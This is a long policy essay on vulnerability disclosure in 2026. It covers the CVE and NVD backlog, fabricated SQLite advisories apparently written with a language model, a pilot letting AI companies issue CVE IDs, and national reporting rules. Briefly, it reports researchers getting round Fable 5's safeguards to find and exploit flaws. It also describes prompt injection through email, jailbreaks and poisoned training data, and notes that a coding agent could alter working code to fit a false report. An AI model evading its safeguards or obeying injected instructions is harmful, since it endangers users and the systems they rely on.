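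CISA gave AI as a reason for the directive because it increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged organizations outside government to adopt similar policies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that the directive does not bind contractors, but agencies have to review their contracts with those that run or support government systems.

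The approach makes sense when nobody can fix every vulnerability. It also makes the loss of NIST's second severity score matter less, because none of the four factors is a CVSS score. CISA supplies the data for three of them. For the fourth, each agency has to work out which of its systems attackers can reach.

But an agency cannot apply the four factors until it knows that it has the affected product, and an agency whose scanner depends on CPE names still needs NIST for that. If NIST takes one business day to add the product name, the agency may have used a third of a three-day limit before its scanner can find the flaw.

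### NIST's request for ideas

The inspector general recommended that NIST write a strategic plan and a separate plan for the backlog, with a target date for clearing it. NIST agreed to all six of the report's recommendations. On 12 August 2026 it published a request for information with 30 questions about what the NVD should change and how to use AI, and gave the public until 13 October to answer. NIST wants vulnerability management to become "continuous, contextual, and automated", according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

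Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI is good at finding obscure flaws but that people should not yet trust it to fix critical systems. Enrichment is a safer place to start using AI, because an analyst can correct a wrong weakness type later, whereas a bad fix can shut down a hospital's computers.

Outside proposals go beyond adding AI to the present process. In *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), ITIF asks NIST to coordinate better with other agencies, modernize its infrastructure and rebuild trust. Replying to NIST on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, Leiserson and colleagues argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management, and therefore call for structural changes.

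The queue figures are a reason to look beyond NIST for this work. It is easiest to add a product name in the original record, because the CNA that writes it is often the product's maker and knows exactly which versions have the flaw. NIST cannot require CNAs to do this, and CISA did not propose it in its white paper. Small volunteer projects would need software that fills in the name for them. Until the rules change, NIST's analysts or the companies that use the product will have to add any name the CNA leaves out.

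## False reports and AI companies as issuers of identifiers

In late July 2026, the CVE Program published a batch of records for flaws that did not exist. They came from 55 advisories that one account had posted on GitHub. Many concerned SQLite, a widely used free database engine built into phones, browsers and other products. Berger (2026) concluded in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that somebody had made up 54 of the 55 advisories, apparently with a language model. The remaining one described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

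Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested six of the SQLite advisories. Each described a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Berger compiled the official versions of SQLite and ran the attack from each advisory alongside a tool that detects memory errors. Three of the attacks ran as ordinary queries. SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before they reached the supposed flaw. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added in mid-2025, well after the version named in the advisory. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long.

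The evidence that AI wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they are false. Berger relied on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and such programs make mistakes. But the advisories cite functions that do not exist, which is a typical error of language models, so AI probably did write them.

### From a web form to a maximum score

The false reports got past several organizations before anyone compared them with SQLite's code. The table combines Berger's account with two others. *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) gives the view of SQLite's lead developer, and *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026) is the ticket Nair opened for Fedora, a version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors.

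| Step | What happened | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's public form | Somebody requested the numbers | No real proof of identity, and no working attack required |
| MITRE as a CNA | It published the records, at least two with "n/a" for product details | Nobody contacted SQLite's developers |
| NVD and CISA | They showed three of the six tested flaws as critical and three as high | Nobody compared the claims with the code |
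| Red Hat | It scored one flaw 10.0 and sent tickets to Fedora's packagers | It set the score before anyone had tested the flaw |
| Fedora | A packager rejected two of the reports within five hours | None, but the CVE records did not change |

Red Hat gave the maximum score to a flaw that did not exist, then cut it to 7.6 a day later. The CVE record for the flaw had a score of 9.8.

Unlike the others, Fedora's packager, Petr Khartskhaev, read the code and tried the attack. On 28 July he called two of the reports "completely bogus". He noticed that the line numbers matched a much newer version of SQLite than the one named in the advisory, so whoever or whatever wrote it had probably worked from real code. But even in that version, the function stopped immediately after releasing the memory, so it could not have used it again. The next day, Red Hat was still showing the 10.0 score for another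 flaw from the batch.

Berger partly blames the slowdown in NIST's enrichment since 2024. This is a weaker explanation than it seems, because NIST's analysts do not reproduce flaws even when they examine a record. The NVD's data for three of the six records included a product name for SQLite 3.41.0, a detail that many genuine records now lack. SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* reports that CISA had also enriched the records. A careful analyst might have noticed that SQLite's own list of vulnerabilities mentioned none of them, but more enrichment could also have made the false records look more credible.

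MITRE rejected the records on 31 July. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, thought it had rejected "the whole lot", in which case the one real bug also lost its CVE number. Other organizations' copies of a record can remain after it is rejected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* still begins by describing a flaw in SQLite before explaining that SQLite's developers call it fictitious and that the CNA has rejected it.

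The 54 fabricated records are about 0.05% of those published in 2026 by mid-November, so they hardly affect the yearly count, but they burden the people who have to deal with them. A company that automatically prioritizes critical flaws would have assigned staff to these. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, thinks AI agents that fix bugs are the most likely to be misled. Berger says an agent might look for the missing function, fail to find it, and change working code to fit the report.

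### Why false records are easier to file than to remove

Coopersmith, who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, describes an "honor system" in which MITRE and most other CNAs that assign identifiers to flaws in other people's code trust requesters to have checked their reports. These CNAs often lack the money, software or details to reproduce the flaw themselves, whereas a software maker that is a CNA can check a report against its own code.

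Hipp complains that MITRE accepts reports from anyone without validation but demands extensive validation before removing one. One commenter in the same discussion compared MITRE to a librarian who catalogs reports without vetting them. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers itself, as a CNA, so the program's rules made it responsible for contacting SQLite and for the accuracy of the records. The second commenter has the stronger argument. MITRE could not realistically have tested every report, but it could easily have emailed Hipp.

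A language model can write a plausible advisory in about a minute. Refuting one requires finding the right version of the code, reading it, building it and trying the attack. If that took half an hour per report, refuting the 54 false ones would take 27 hours. Volunteers would do much of that work, and their only benefit would be the removal of a false claim about their software.

According to the SQLite project's page on vulnerabilities, some hackers are rewarded based on how many CVEs they write and how severe those are. The project also says that every past flaw in SQLite required an attacker who could run their own database commands or supply a malicious database file, which few real applications allow. Even a genuine SQLite record may therefore matter less than its severity score suggests.

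A project can protect itself by becoming a CNA. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did so a few years ago to stop what its lead developer calls "bogus CVEs". Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that the project has since published 57 records and finds the work easy because it already had a process for assessing reports. But curl now also judges its own mistakes, and the post is about an issue to which the project declined to assign a CVE identifier.

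Hipp looked at the instructions for becoming a CNA and decided against it: "I think I have enough process in my life already". A foundation can do some of this work for its projects. In November 2026 Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, began issuing all its CVE IDs through the OpenJS Foundation, whose CNA already served Express, webpack and other projects. The foundation offers this service only to projects it hosts.

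### Good AI reports about the same software

SQLite's developers also received many correct AI-assisted reports in 2026. In a blog post, Voss describes an AI agent noticing that a special value could cause trouble in a function that SQLite's tests had run many thousands of times. The developers fixed the bug the same day, before any release contained it. After version 3.53.0 came out in April, they received what Voss, following the release notes, calls a huge rush of AI-aided reports. Version 3.53.4 mostly fixed bugs that AI had found. By August the reports were fewer and increasingly insignificant.

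SQLite had its best and worst experiences with AI reports within a few months of each other. The agent's report reached people who knew the code and could quickly accept or dismiss it. The false advisories went to MITRE, and SQLite's developers learned of the advisories only when security analysts began writing to them.

*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner now sends the model's findings to maintainers without human review, but only for open-source projects that ask for them. Anthropic announced the scanner as part of a wider effort with security firms, which *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) covers. Human checking has been a bottleneck for Anthropic, so the scanner should get real flaws to maintainers sooner, but it leaves the checking to them.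 That seems fair if they have agreed to it and can stop. A bad report that stays with the maintainer also doesn't set off anyone's vulnerability scanner, whereas the damage in July came from publishing first.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

CISA wants the companies that build the strongest AI models to be "better represented" in the CVE Program, the agency's Lindsey Cerkovnik said in April 2026 (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). She acknowledged that some AI tools find things "with less value". That summer the program announced a pilot under which selected AI companies could assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find with their own models.

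The terms are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. They come on top of the ordinary CNA rules. Before it publishes a record, a participant must:

- have reproducible evidence of the flaw, and have a person validate it
- check the severity "where practical" and give the weakness type
- link to the product's code or download page and state the affected versions
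- check for duplicates, and consult its Root if it is unclear who should assign the number
- notify the maker, and propose a fix if it can, unless the maker does not want one

The AI company cannot number a flaw if the maker is a CNA, or if the program's list of partners names the maker under another CNA. If a product's security policy names a different CNA, the company must first try to work with that CNA. It must tell any other maker that the maker can choose its own CNA. If no CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record.

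If a participant's model found flaws in Windows and SQLite, only Microsoft could assign an identifier to the Windows flaw, because Microsoft is a CNA. SQLite has no CNA, so the AI company could identify that flaw itself after three days. The pilot thus gives AI companies the most freedom to assign identifiers for software from small firms and volunteer projects, which are also the least likely to read and answer a report within three days.

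The 72-hour rule determines who issues the number and sets no deadline for a fix. Participants must have a documented process for coordinated disclosure of medium- and high-severity flaws and keep avoidable exposure to a minimum, but the terms set no minimum time for repairs. A company that used the full 72 hours could publish a flaw in a volunteer project before anyone had fixed it. A short addition to the terms would prevent this.

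The requirement for evidence would have stopped all six SQLite reports that Berger tested, because none of the attacks worked. However, those reports came through MITRE's public form, which the pilot does not change. The pilot sets stricter standards for a few large companies with reputations to protect, while anonymous requesters can carry on as before. The terms also do not specify who, apart from the company itself, would examine its evidence.

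One confusing sentence in the terms says that the pilot should focus research on widely used "frontier labs' products and applications", which sounds like the AI companies' own products. The rules about contacting other makers would then have little purpose. Government Executive describes the focus as flaws that the companies find in research with their own models, which fits the rest of the terms better.

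### Participants and results

The program's terms, the Board's published minutes for August and early September, and Government Executive's report do not name any participants. Officials have said that OpenAI and Anthropic ought to be involved, but this doesn't show that either has joined. There are no published results.

The pilot lasts six months and ends with a formal review of its outcomes, risks, workload and value to the people who use CVE records. The program can then continue, change, expand or end the pilot. The terms give no starting date, but if the six months began around the announcement, the review is due in early 2027. In the meantime, the CVE Board plans to track problems publicly on GitHub. DiMolfetta reported that Cerkovnik, who made the public case for the pilot, planned to start a new job in November, so she would not be at CISA for the review.

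Other CNAs have raised concerns. On 19 August the CVE Board asked a small group to examine scope, duplicates and credit for discoveries, and to recommend changes or confirm that none were needed. Duplicates could be a serious problem, because two AI companies that search the same open-source project with similar models will probably find some of the same flaws, and neither can see what the other's reserved IDs are for. Both could contact the maker in the same week, wait three days and publish a record for the same flaw.

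### Whether AI companies should issue numbers

The best reason for the pilot is the number of findings. Anthropic alone has reported thousands to open-source projects, about seven for each project. If many of those projects have no CNA, somebody else has to write the records, and the finder already has the evidence. A company that can describe a flaw and propose a fix is better placed to do this than a MITRE analyst working only from a web form. The company is also easier to hold to account than the owner of a throwaway GitHub account, because the program can identify it and withdraw its status.

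The main objection to AI companies issuing identifiers is a conflict of interest. The same company would find the flaws, sell the tool that found them and publish the official records. Each severe record would advertise its model, which would tempt the company to exaggerate flaws, whereas software makers that issue identifiers for flaws in their own products are tempted to play them down. Forkast adds that AI companies' own complex products give attackers new targets, even as these companies become the main finders of flaws in everyone else's.

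The pilot's limits address part of this problem. An AI company cannot overrule a maker that is a CNA, and it must not assign identifiers to flaws that have no real-world importance. The limits are weakest on severity, which participants must validate only where practical. Assessors often disagree about how severe a flaw is, so a company could favor high scores without breaking any rule. The program could ask someone else to check a random sample of each participant's records, including the evidence, and publish the error rate, which would also give the six-month review something to measure.

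OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, which gives governments that already worry about American control another reason for doubt. ENISA's Johannes Kaspar Clos nevertheless told Infosecurity Magazine that he would welcome AI companies as CNAs and called Anthropic a rightful candidate. He was more concerned that companies disclose what such models can do before releasing them. The pilot seems to add little dependence on American companies for assigning identifiers, because another CNA could take over a participant's work. Dependence on the models that find the flaws is a bigger problem, and ending the pilot would not reduce it. European firms can also become CNAs without the pilot, as AISLE has done under ENISA.

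### Many flaws under one number

Some organizations are responding to the rise in volume by putting several flaws under one CVE ID. In August, MITRE's secretariat told the CVE Board about a CNA, unnamed in the minutes, that had done this because of growing volumes and for efficiency. Cisco's advisories from that summer follow a similar practice. Everywan, a vendor's blog, counted 21 CVE IDs in four of these advisories, including five with scores of 10.0, and found that each ID covered more than one bug.

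Databases have never fully agreed on what counts as one flaw. VulDB's *Splitting* explains that some create one entry for a company's whole monthly set of fixes, while others create one for every affected input, partly to inflate their statistics. Jericho (2026), in *VDB Woes*, cites a 2006 CVE ID that corresponds to 66 separate vulnerabilities in another database. But the CVE Program once issued three IDs for the same function in the same file of one product.

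Suppose an AI model finds 12 flaws of three weakness types in a product, and the maker fixes them all in one update.

| Rule | CVE IDs | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|
| One ID per flaw | 12 | They can track each flaw but have 12 records to process |
| One ID per weakness type | 3 | An attack on one flaw makes its whole group look exploited |
| One ID per update | 1 | They get a single alert but cannot tell the flaws apart |

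The last rule is the most convenient for a company that can install the update immediately. It works badly for a company that can't, or for a Linux distributor that repairs old versions one flaw at a time. It also makes break-ins harder to investigate, because investigators need to know which of the 12 flaws the attacker used.

Grouping would also make the yearly totals much harder to interpret, because a fall next year could mean that software had improved or that a few large CNAs had changed how they count. If CNAs had put a fifth of this year's first 100,000 flaws into groups of four, they would have published 15,000 fewer records for the same software. The share of records counted as exploited could also rise without any more attacks. If attackers use 14 flaws out of 1,000, the share is 1.4% when each flaw has its own record. If all 1,000 were put into groups of four, up to 14 of the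 250 records would count as exploited, or 5.6%.

The CVE Board favours a separate ID for each vulnerability. On 2 September it agreed to prepare a rule change that would replace "SHOULD" with "MUST" wherever the rules call for one vulnerability per CVE ID, and to put the change to a one-week vote. It also planned to review existing records that group vulnerabilities together. CNAs that did not comply would first get a notice, then face correction or retraining, then stronger penalties and possibly removal.

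This is the right choice, because software can combine 12 records that share a fix but cannot identify 12 separate flaws from one vague record. Makers can still save readers time by covering all 12 in one advisory. The rule means more work for CNAs and NIST just as the number of flaws is rising, and the threat of removal may not persuade a large vendor. The Board could make the rule easier to follow by providing a tool that creates a set of linked records from one submission, with the shared details already filled in.

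## Who learns of a flaw before it is public

The CVE Program records only the flaws that somebody has decided to publish. So a government that reads every new record within minutes can still learn of a dangerous flaw weeks after a foreign company or a rival government did.

### From discovery to publication

Researchers commonly give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. Mosk explains that many makers also release fixes on regular dates, monthly at Microsoft and quarterly at Oracle, so a fix can be ready for weeks before customers hear of the flaw.

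The group of people who know grows at each stage.

| Stage | Who joins those who know | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder | Nothing |
| Private report | The maker, and sometimes a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Nothing |
| Reserved number | The CNA, if the maker is not one | At most a CVE ID without details |
| Work on the fix | Outsiders whom the maker asks for help, and any government with a right to a report | Nothing |
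| Publication | Everyone else, including attackers | The record, and usually a fix |

People who learn of a flaw early can protect themselves first, which matters because attackers can find the same flaw at any stage. Before React2Shell was announced, hosting companies were already working on temporary protections for their customers. A hospital that ran the same code on its own server had no reason to do anything.

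Nobody knows exactly how long the secret period usually lasts. Mosk measures the time between reserving a CVE ID and publishing the record, and treats it as a minimum because makers typically reserve an ID only after accepting a report. But Meta had reserved React2Shell's ID long before anyone reported the flaw.

### Europe's duty to report attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives governments early notice of some flaws. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell hardware or software in the EU have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that this duty began on schedule, more than a year before the law's technical requirements for products take effect.

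The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available

A company files each report once, through the platform described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The report normally goes to ENISA and, at the same time, to the response team in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That team then informs its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. The duty to report does not yet apply to open-source stewards, the organizations that support free software.

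Europe would probably not have learned of React2Shell any sooner under the law, because the known attacks began after React announced the flaw. The law matters more for zero-days, the tiny share of flaws that attackers use before the maker has disclosed them.

In those few cases, an early warning could be valuable. Mosk cites research showing that after someone detects an attack on a zero-day, a fix takes a median of 9 days and an average of 34. A response team that heard of the attack within 24 hours would typically have about a week to prepare before a fix existed.

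But the team might not yet know what to prepare for. According to ENISA, the early warning has to contain little more than a title and the names of the company and product. The company can wait until the 72-hour notification to describe the general nature of the flaw and the steps users can take.

Any spy who broke into the platform could use its collection of unfixed flaws. Governments that receive the reports might also be tempted to use the flaws, since a response team could pass a report to its own country's intelligence service.

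The law includes exceptions meant to limit the spread of the most sensitive reports. The team that first receives a report can delay sharing it if sharing would create a greater security risk, and the Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. In rarer cases, a company can mark its 72-hour notification so that ENISA at first receives only part of it. One ground for this is that further sharing would harm the essential interests of the country receiving the report. These exceptions reduce the risk of a leak, but they also allow one country to know about a flaw before the others do.

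ENISA must tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident on the platform. It must also publish regular trend reports, but the first is not due until September 2028. The platform has operated for three months, which is too short a time to show whether governments handle the reports of flaws they receive responsibly.

### China's duty to report every flaw

China's rules cover far more. Since September 2021, makers have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix is available, and may not share them with any foreign organization other than the maker.

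The ban on early publication resembles coordinated disclosure and has the same sensible purpose. But researchers elsewhere can set a deadline and publish if the maker ignores it. Under the Chinese rule, a maker that never produces a fix can keep a researcher quiet indefinitely.

Which flaws companies must report matters more than whether they have 24 or 48 hours to report them. By the time a company reports a flaw under the European law, at least one attacker is already using it. The Chinese ministry also receives reports of flaws that no attacker has found. These flaws are much more useful for spying because nobody is defending against them.

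The evidence that China misuses these reports is suggestive but circumstantial. The delays that Recorded Future found in one of China's national databases predate the rules. In 2022 Microsoft judged that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the reporting requirement. The timing fits, but those groups may also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

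The Chinese government has shown that it wants to learn of flaws early. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported the Log4Shell flaw to the software's developers in November 2021. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government, according to Chinese media.

Most known flaws in Chinese products eventually become public. Mosk counted 2,099 that affected Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026, and 94% had a CVE ID. VulDB issued 44% of the Chinese firms' CVE IDs on behalf of researchers, so many flaws reached the CVE Program without the maker's help. These figures cannot show what the ministry did with a flaw before publication, or how many flaws were never published.

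### The American clearinghouse

The United States relies more on voluntary cooperation, but its government also finds flaws itself and sometimes keeps them secret. A charter published in November 2017 sets out how agencies decide whether to tell the product's maker (Security Today, *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency*, 2017). These agencies include the Commerce Department and the CIA. They weigh a flaw's severity against other interests and must review any decision to withhold it after a year, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

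The WannaCry attack had already shown the risk of keeping flaws secret earlier that year, when it spread to about 150 countries and disrupted Britain's health service. The attackers used a tool stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm findings and distribute fixes. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury in charge and required it to consult the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle in July and said it was already receiving reports.

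Gold Eagle will use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws, and outsiders can submit flaws found by AI through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they also thought the project could help organizations decide what to patch first.

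For other countries, the important question is how long participants can keep a finding to themselves. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that the launch announcement did not settle this, or whether a participating software maker may warn its customers abroad. Neither the order nor the announcement prohibits holding back a reported flaw for intelligence use. The 2017 charter might provide some protection, but it leaves the decision to the US government.

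| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that attackers are exploiting | All flaws that makers know of in their products | Those that participants share with or find through Gold Eagle |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days | None |
| First recipient | A national response team and, normally, ENISA | The industry ministry | Gold Eagle |
| Onward sharing | Other EU teams, sometimes after a delay | No details to foreign organizations except the maker | Terms unclear at launch |

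A country outside these three systems could copy the European law, but one with a small market has less power to make foreign companies comply. Without such a law or a private agreement with the makers, a country has to wait until a flaw is published.

### Who gets the models that find flaws

A company that can search its code with the best available model may learn of a flaw before anyone else. Anthropic decided who could do this with Mythos Preview. IBM and the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing all had their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic gave more than 40 other organizations access at the launch but did not name them.

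The roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic added on 2 June came from over 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

Anthropic did not publish their names either. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list of countries that an unnamed source gave the Financial Times. The list has eleven countries in Europe, North America and Oceania, plus India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. A week later BT became the first British company to join publicly, according to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026).

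*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA, a US government agency, got full use of the model only around 10 June, two months after the launch, so being American did not guarantee early access.

Companies in China and Russia could not join, and since September 2025 Anthropic's ban has covered majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Huawei and Lenovo therefore had to search their code with other models, which in mid-2026 were much weaker. On ExploitBench, a US government test of how well models write working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, scored 21.4. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on such tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

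### The June 2026 export-control order

Foreign companies that had access soon learned how easily they could lose it. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern.

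Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to work by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order denied attackers very little. But this account comes from the company whose product the government had blocked, and the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it.

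| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

American defenders were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved its release to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. About 100 US organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its other American and international partners. The next day it announced that it had restored both models, but did not say when each foreign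 partner could use Mythos 5 again.

Organizations abroad probably lost little in practice. The order lasted less than three weeks and did not cover Anthropic's other models, so those that already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Most partners had had access to Mythos 5 for no more than three days.

The order mattered more as a precedent. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, observes that one government had made the decision and that African governments learned of it from the news the following Monday. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but Anthropic's description of the order mentioned no exemption for the institute's staff, so an allied government could help make a model safe and still lose access to it overnight.

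Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Under the voluntary framework in Trump's June order, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. A foreign power company that wants early access may therefore need approval from both an American company and American officials.

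### Restricting the models or sharing their findings

The case for restricting these models is that a tool that finds flaws can also help attackers exploit them. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. When Anthropic widened access in June, it said no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such capabilities. A delay gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools.

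That advantage does not last long. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months of June 2026, a period that has just begun. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, warned of a narrow "defenders' window" and called for a global surge in AI-powered defense, according to *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). A company that gets such a model only after that window closes may have to search its code for flaws while attackers do the same.

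Excluding a company also leaves its customers exposed, wherever they live. A flaw in a Lenovo laptop is as dangerous in a Paris hospital as in Beijing. Outside researchers help to some extent, and more of them received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products after Glasswing began. But they did not have Mythos and usually cannot search a company's private code.

Open-source code reduces the inequality, because Glasswing partners can search it and everyone who installs the resulting fixes benefits, including companies that Anthropic excludes. But until a project publishes its fix, the partners know about the flaw and can protect their own systems immediately, while a company in Nairobi or Shenzhen that runs the same code has no warning.

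This suggests sharing the findings more widely than the models. A trusted organization could search important open-source projects and excluded companies' products for flaws, then report any it finds to their makers. This would make the code safer without giving a potential attacker a general-purpose tool. Anthropic already searches for and reports flaws in many open-source projects.

Under China's reporting rule, a Western company that reports a flaw to a Chinese maker has to assume that the ministry will know about it within two days, probably before a fix exists. If the faulty code also appears in products elsewhere, the report could expose their users to the Chinese state. But keeping quiet would leave the Chinese product's users, wherever they live, exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

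A finder could reduce the danger by preparing a fix before making the report, and by coordinating with the other affected makers so they can all release it quickly. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. Preparing the fix first works best for open-source code, which the finder can read and test. For a closed commercial product, the maker still has to write the fix, and the ministry will probably have the report while the maker is working on it.

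## Flaws in AI systems themselves

AI companies' own products also have flaws, and some differ in kind from the bugs their models find in other people's code. A CVE record works best for a fault in a named product and version that an update can remove. But a flaw in an AI system may come from what a model learned in training, in which case nobody can point to a faulty line of code or be sure that an update has fixed the problem.

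### What a CVE record takes for granted

With React2Shell, a company could compare its version of Next.js with the affected ones and install a fixed release. Customers of a hosted chatbot have no version to check, and its operator can change the model overnight.

A flaw in a model can also be a matter of degree. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical threshold before it counts as a flaw. Suppose a model reveals private data in 30 of 100 attempts, and in 2 of 100 after retraining. Somebody has to decide whether the retrained version is fixed, because a CVE record can list a version only as affected, unaffected or unknown.

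A more basic difference, according to Cisco, is that AI systems generally do not separate commands from data the way traditional software does. A language model receives one stream of text that includes its developer's instructions, the user's question and any email it reads, so it can treat words in an email as a command.

### What the rules say about AI

In March 2024, participants in a CVE Board workshop sorted through examples of AI flaws and concluded that "there is no reason that we cannot assign CVE IDs" to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The rules that followed in May made the program neutral about technology. AI appears only once in the current version, in a rule that CNAs must not treat the type of technology as "the sole basis for determining assignment", so a company cannot refuse a CVE ID just because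 the flaw is in a model.

The general criteria therefore decide the matter. A vulnerability must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it must allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Four other rules matter for AI:

- Getting around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
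- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious may count.
- A CNA should disclose a flaw and give it an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if others need to act on it or assess their risk.
- A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment".

More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. The program's AI Working Group started in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. That December, a CVE Board member warned that outside organizations might define the scope if the program did not. The group then surveyed its members about which cases deserved a CVE ID, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) report "surprisingly mixed results". By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications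 that use models, not in the models themselves.

The CVE Program has since paid more attention to flaws that AI finds than to flaws in AI systems. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery (CVE Program, 2026). Prompt attacks and data leakage came up only in some participants' written comments.

### Four test cases

The table applies the same questions to four kinds of flaw. The last row gives the most likely result under the current rules.

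| | Bug in an AI tool | Hidden instruction | General jailbreak | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A program on the user's computer | A hosted assistant | Many companies' models | A model file and anything built from it |
| Affected version | Releases before the fixed one | The service before a certain date | Often unknown | The exact file |
| Fix | An update | A change on the operator's servers | Retraining or filters, often only partly effective | A clean replacement |
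| Who must know | Users | Customers whose data was at risk | Every affected developer, and companies that use their models | Everyone who downloaded or adapted the file |
| CVE ID? | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Possibly |

### An ordinary bug in an AI tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the developer's computer. The security company Expel lists CVE IDs for several flaws in it, along with the versions that fix them. CVE-2025-54795, for example, could let an attacker run commands, and version 1.0.20 fixed it. The CVE system handles these flaws as it would bugs in any other program.

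Defenders may still miss such flaws. Expel, which sells security services, found that scanning tools covered only 44% of the Claude vulnerabilities on its list. The figure is only for Anthropic's products, but it shows that a good record doesn't help much until scanner makers use it.

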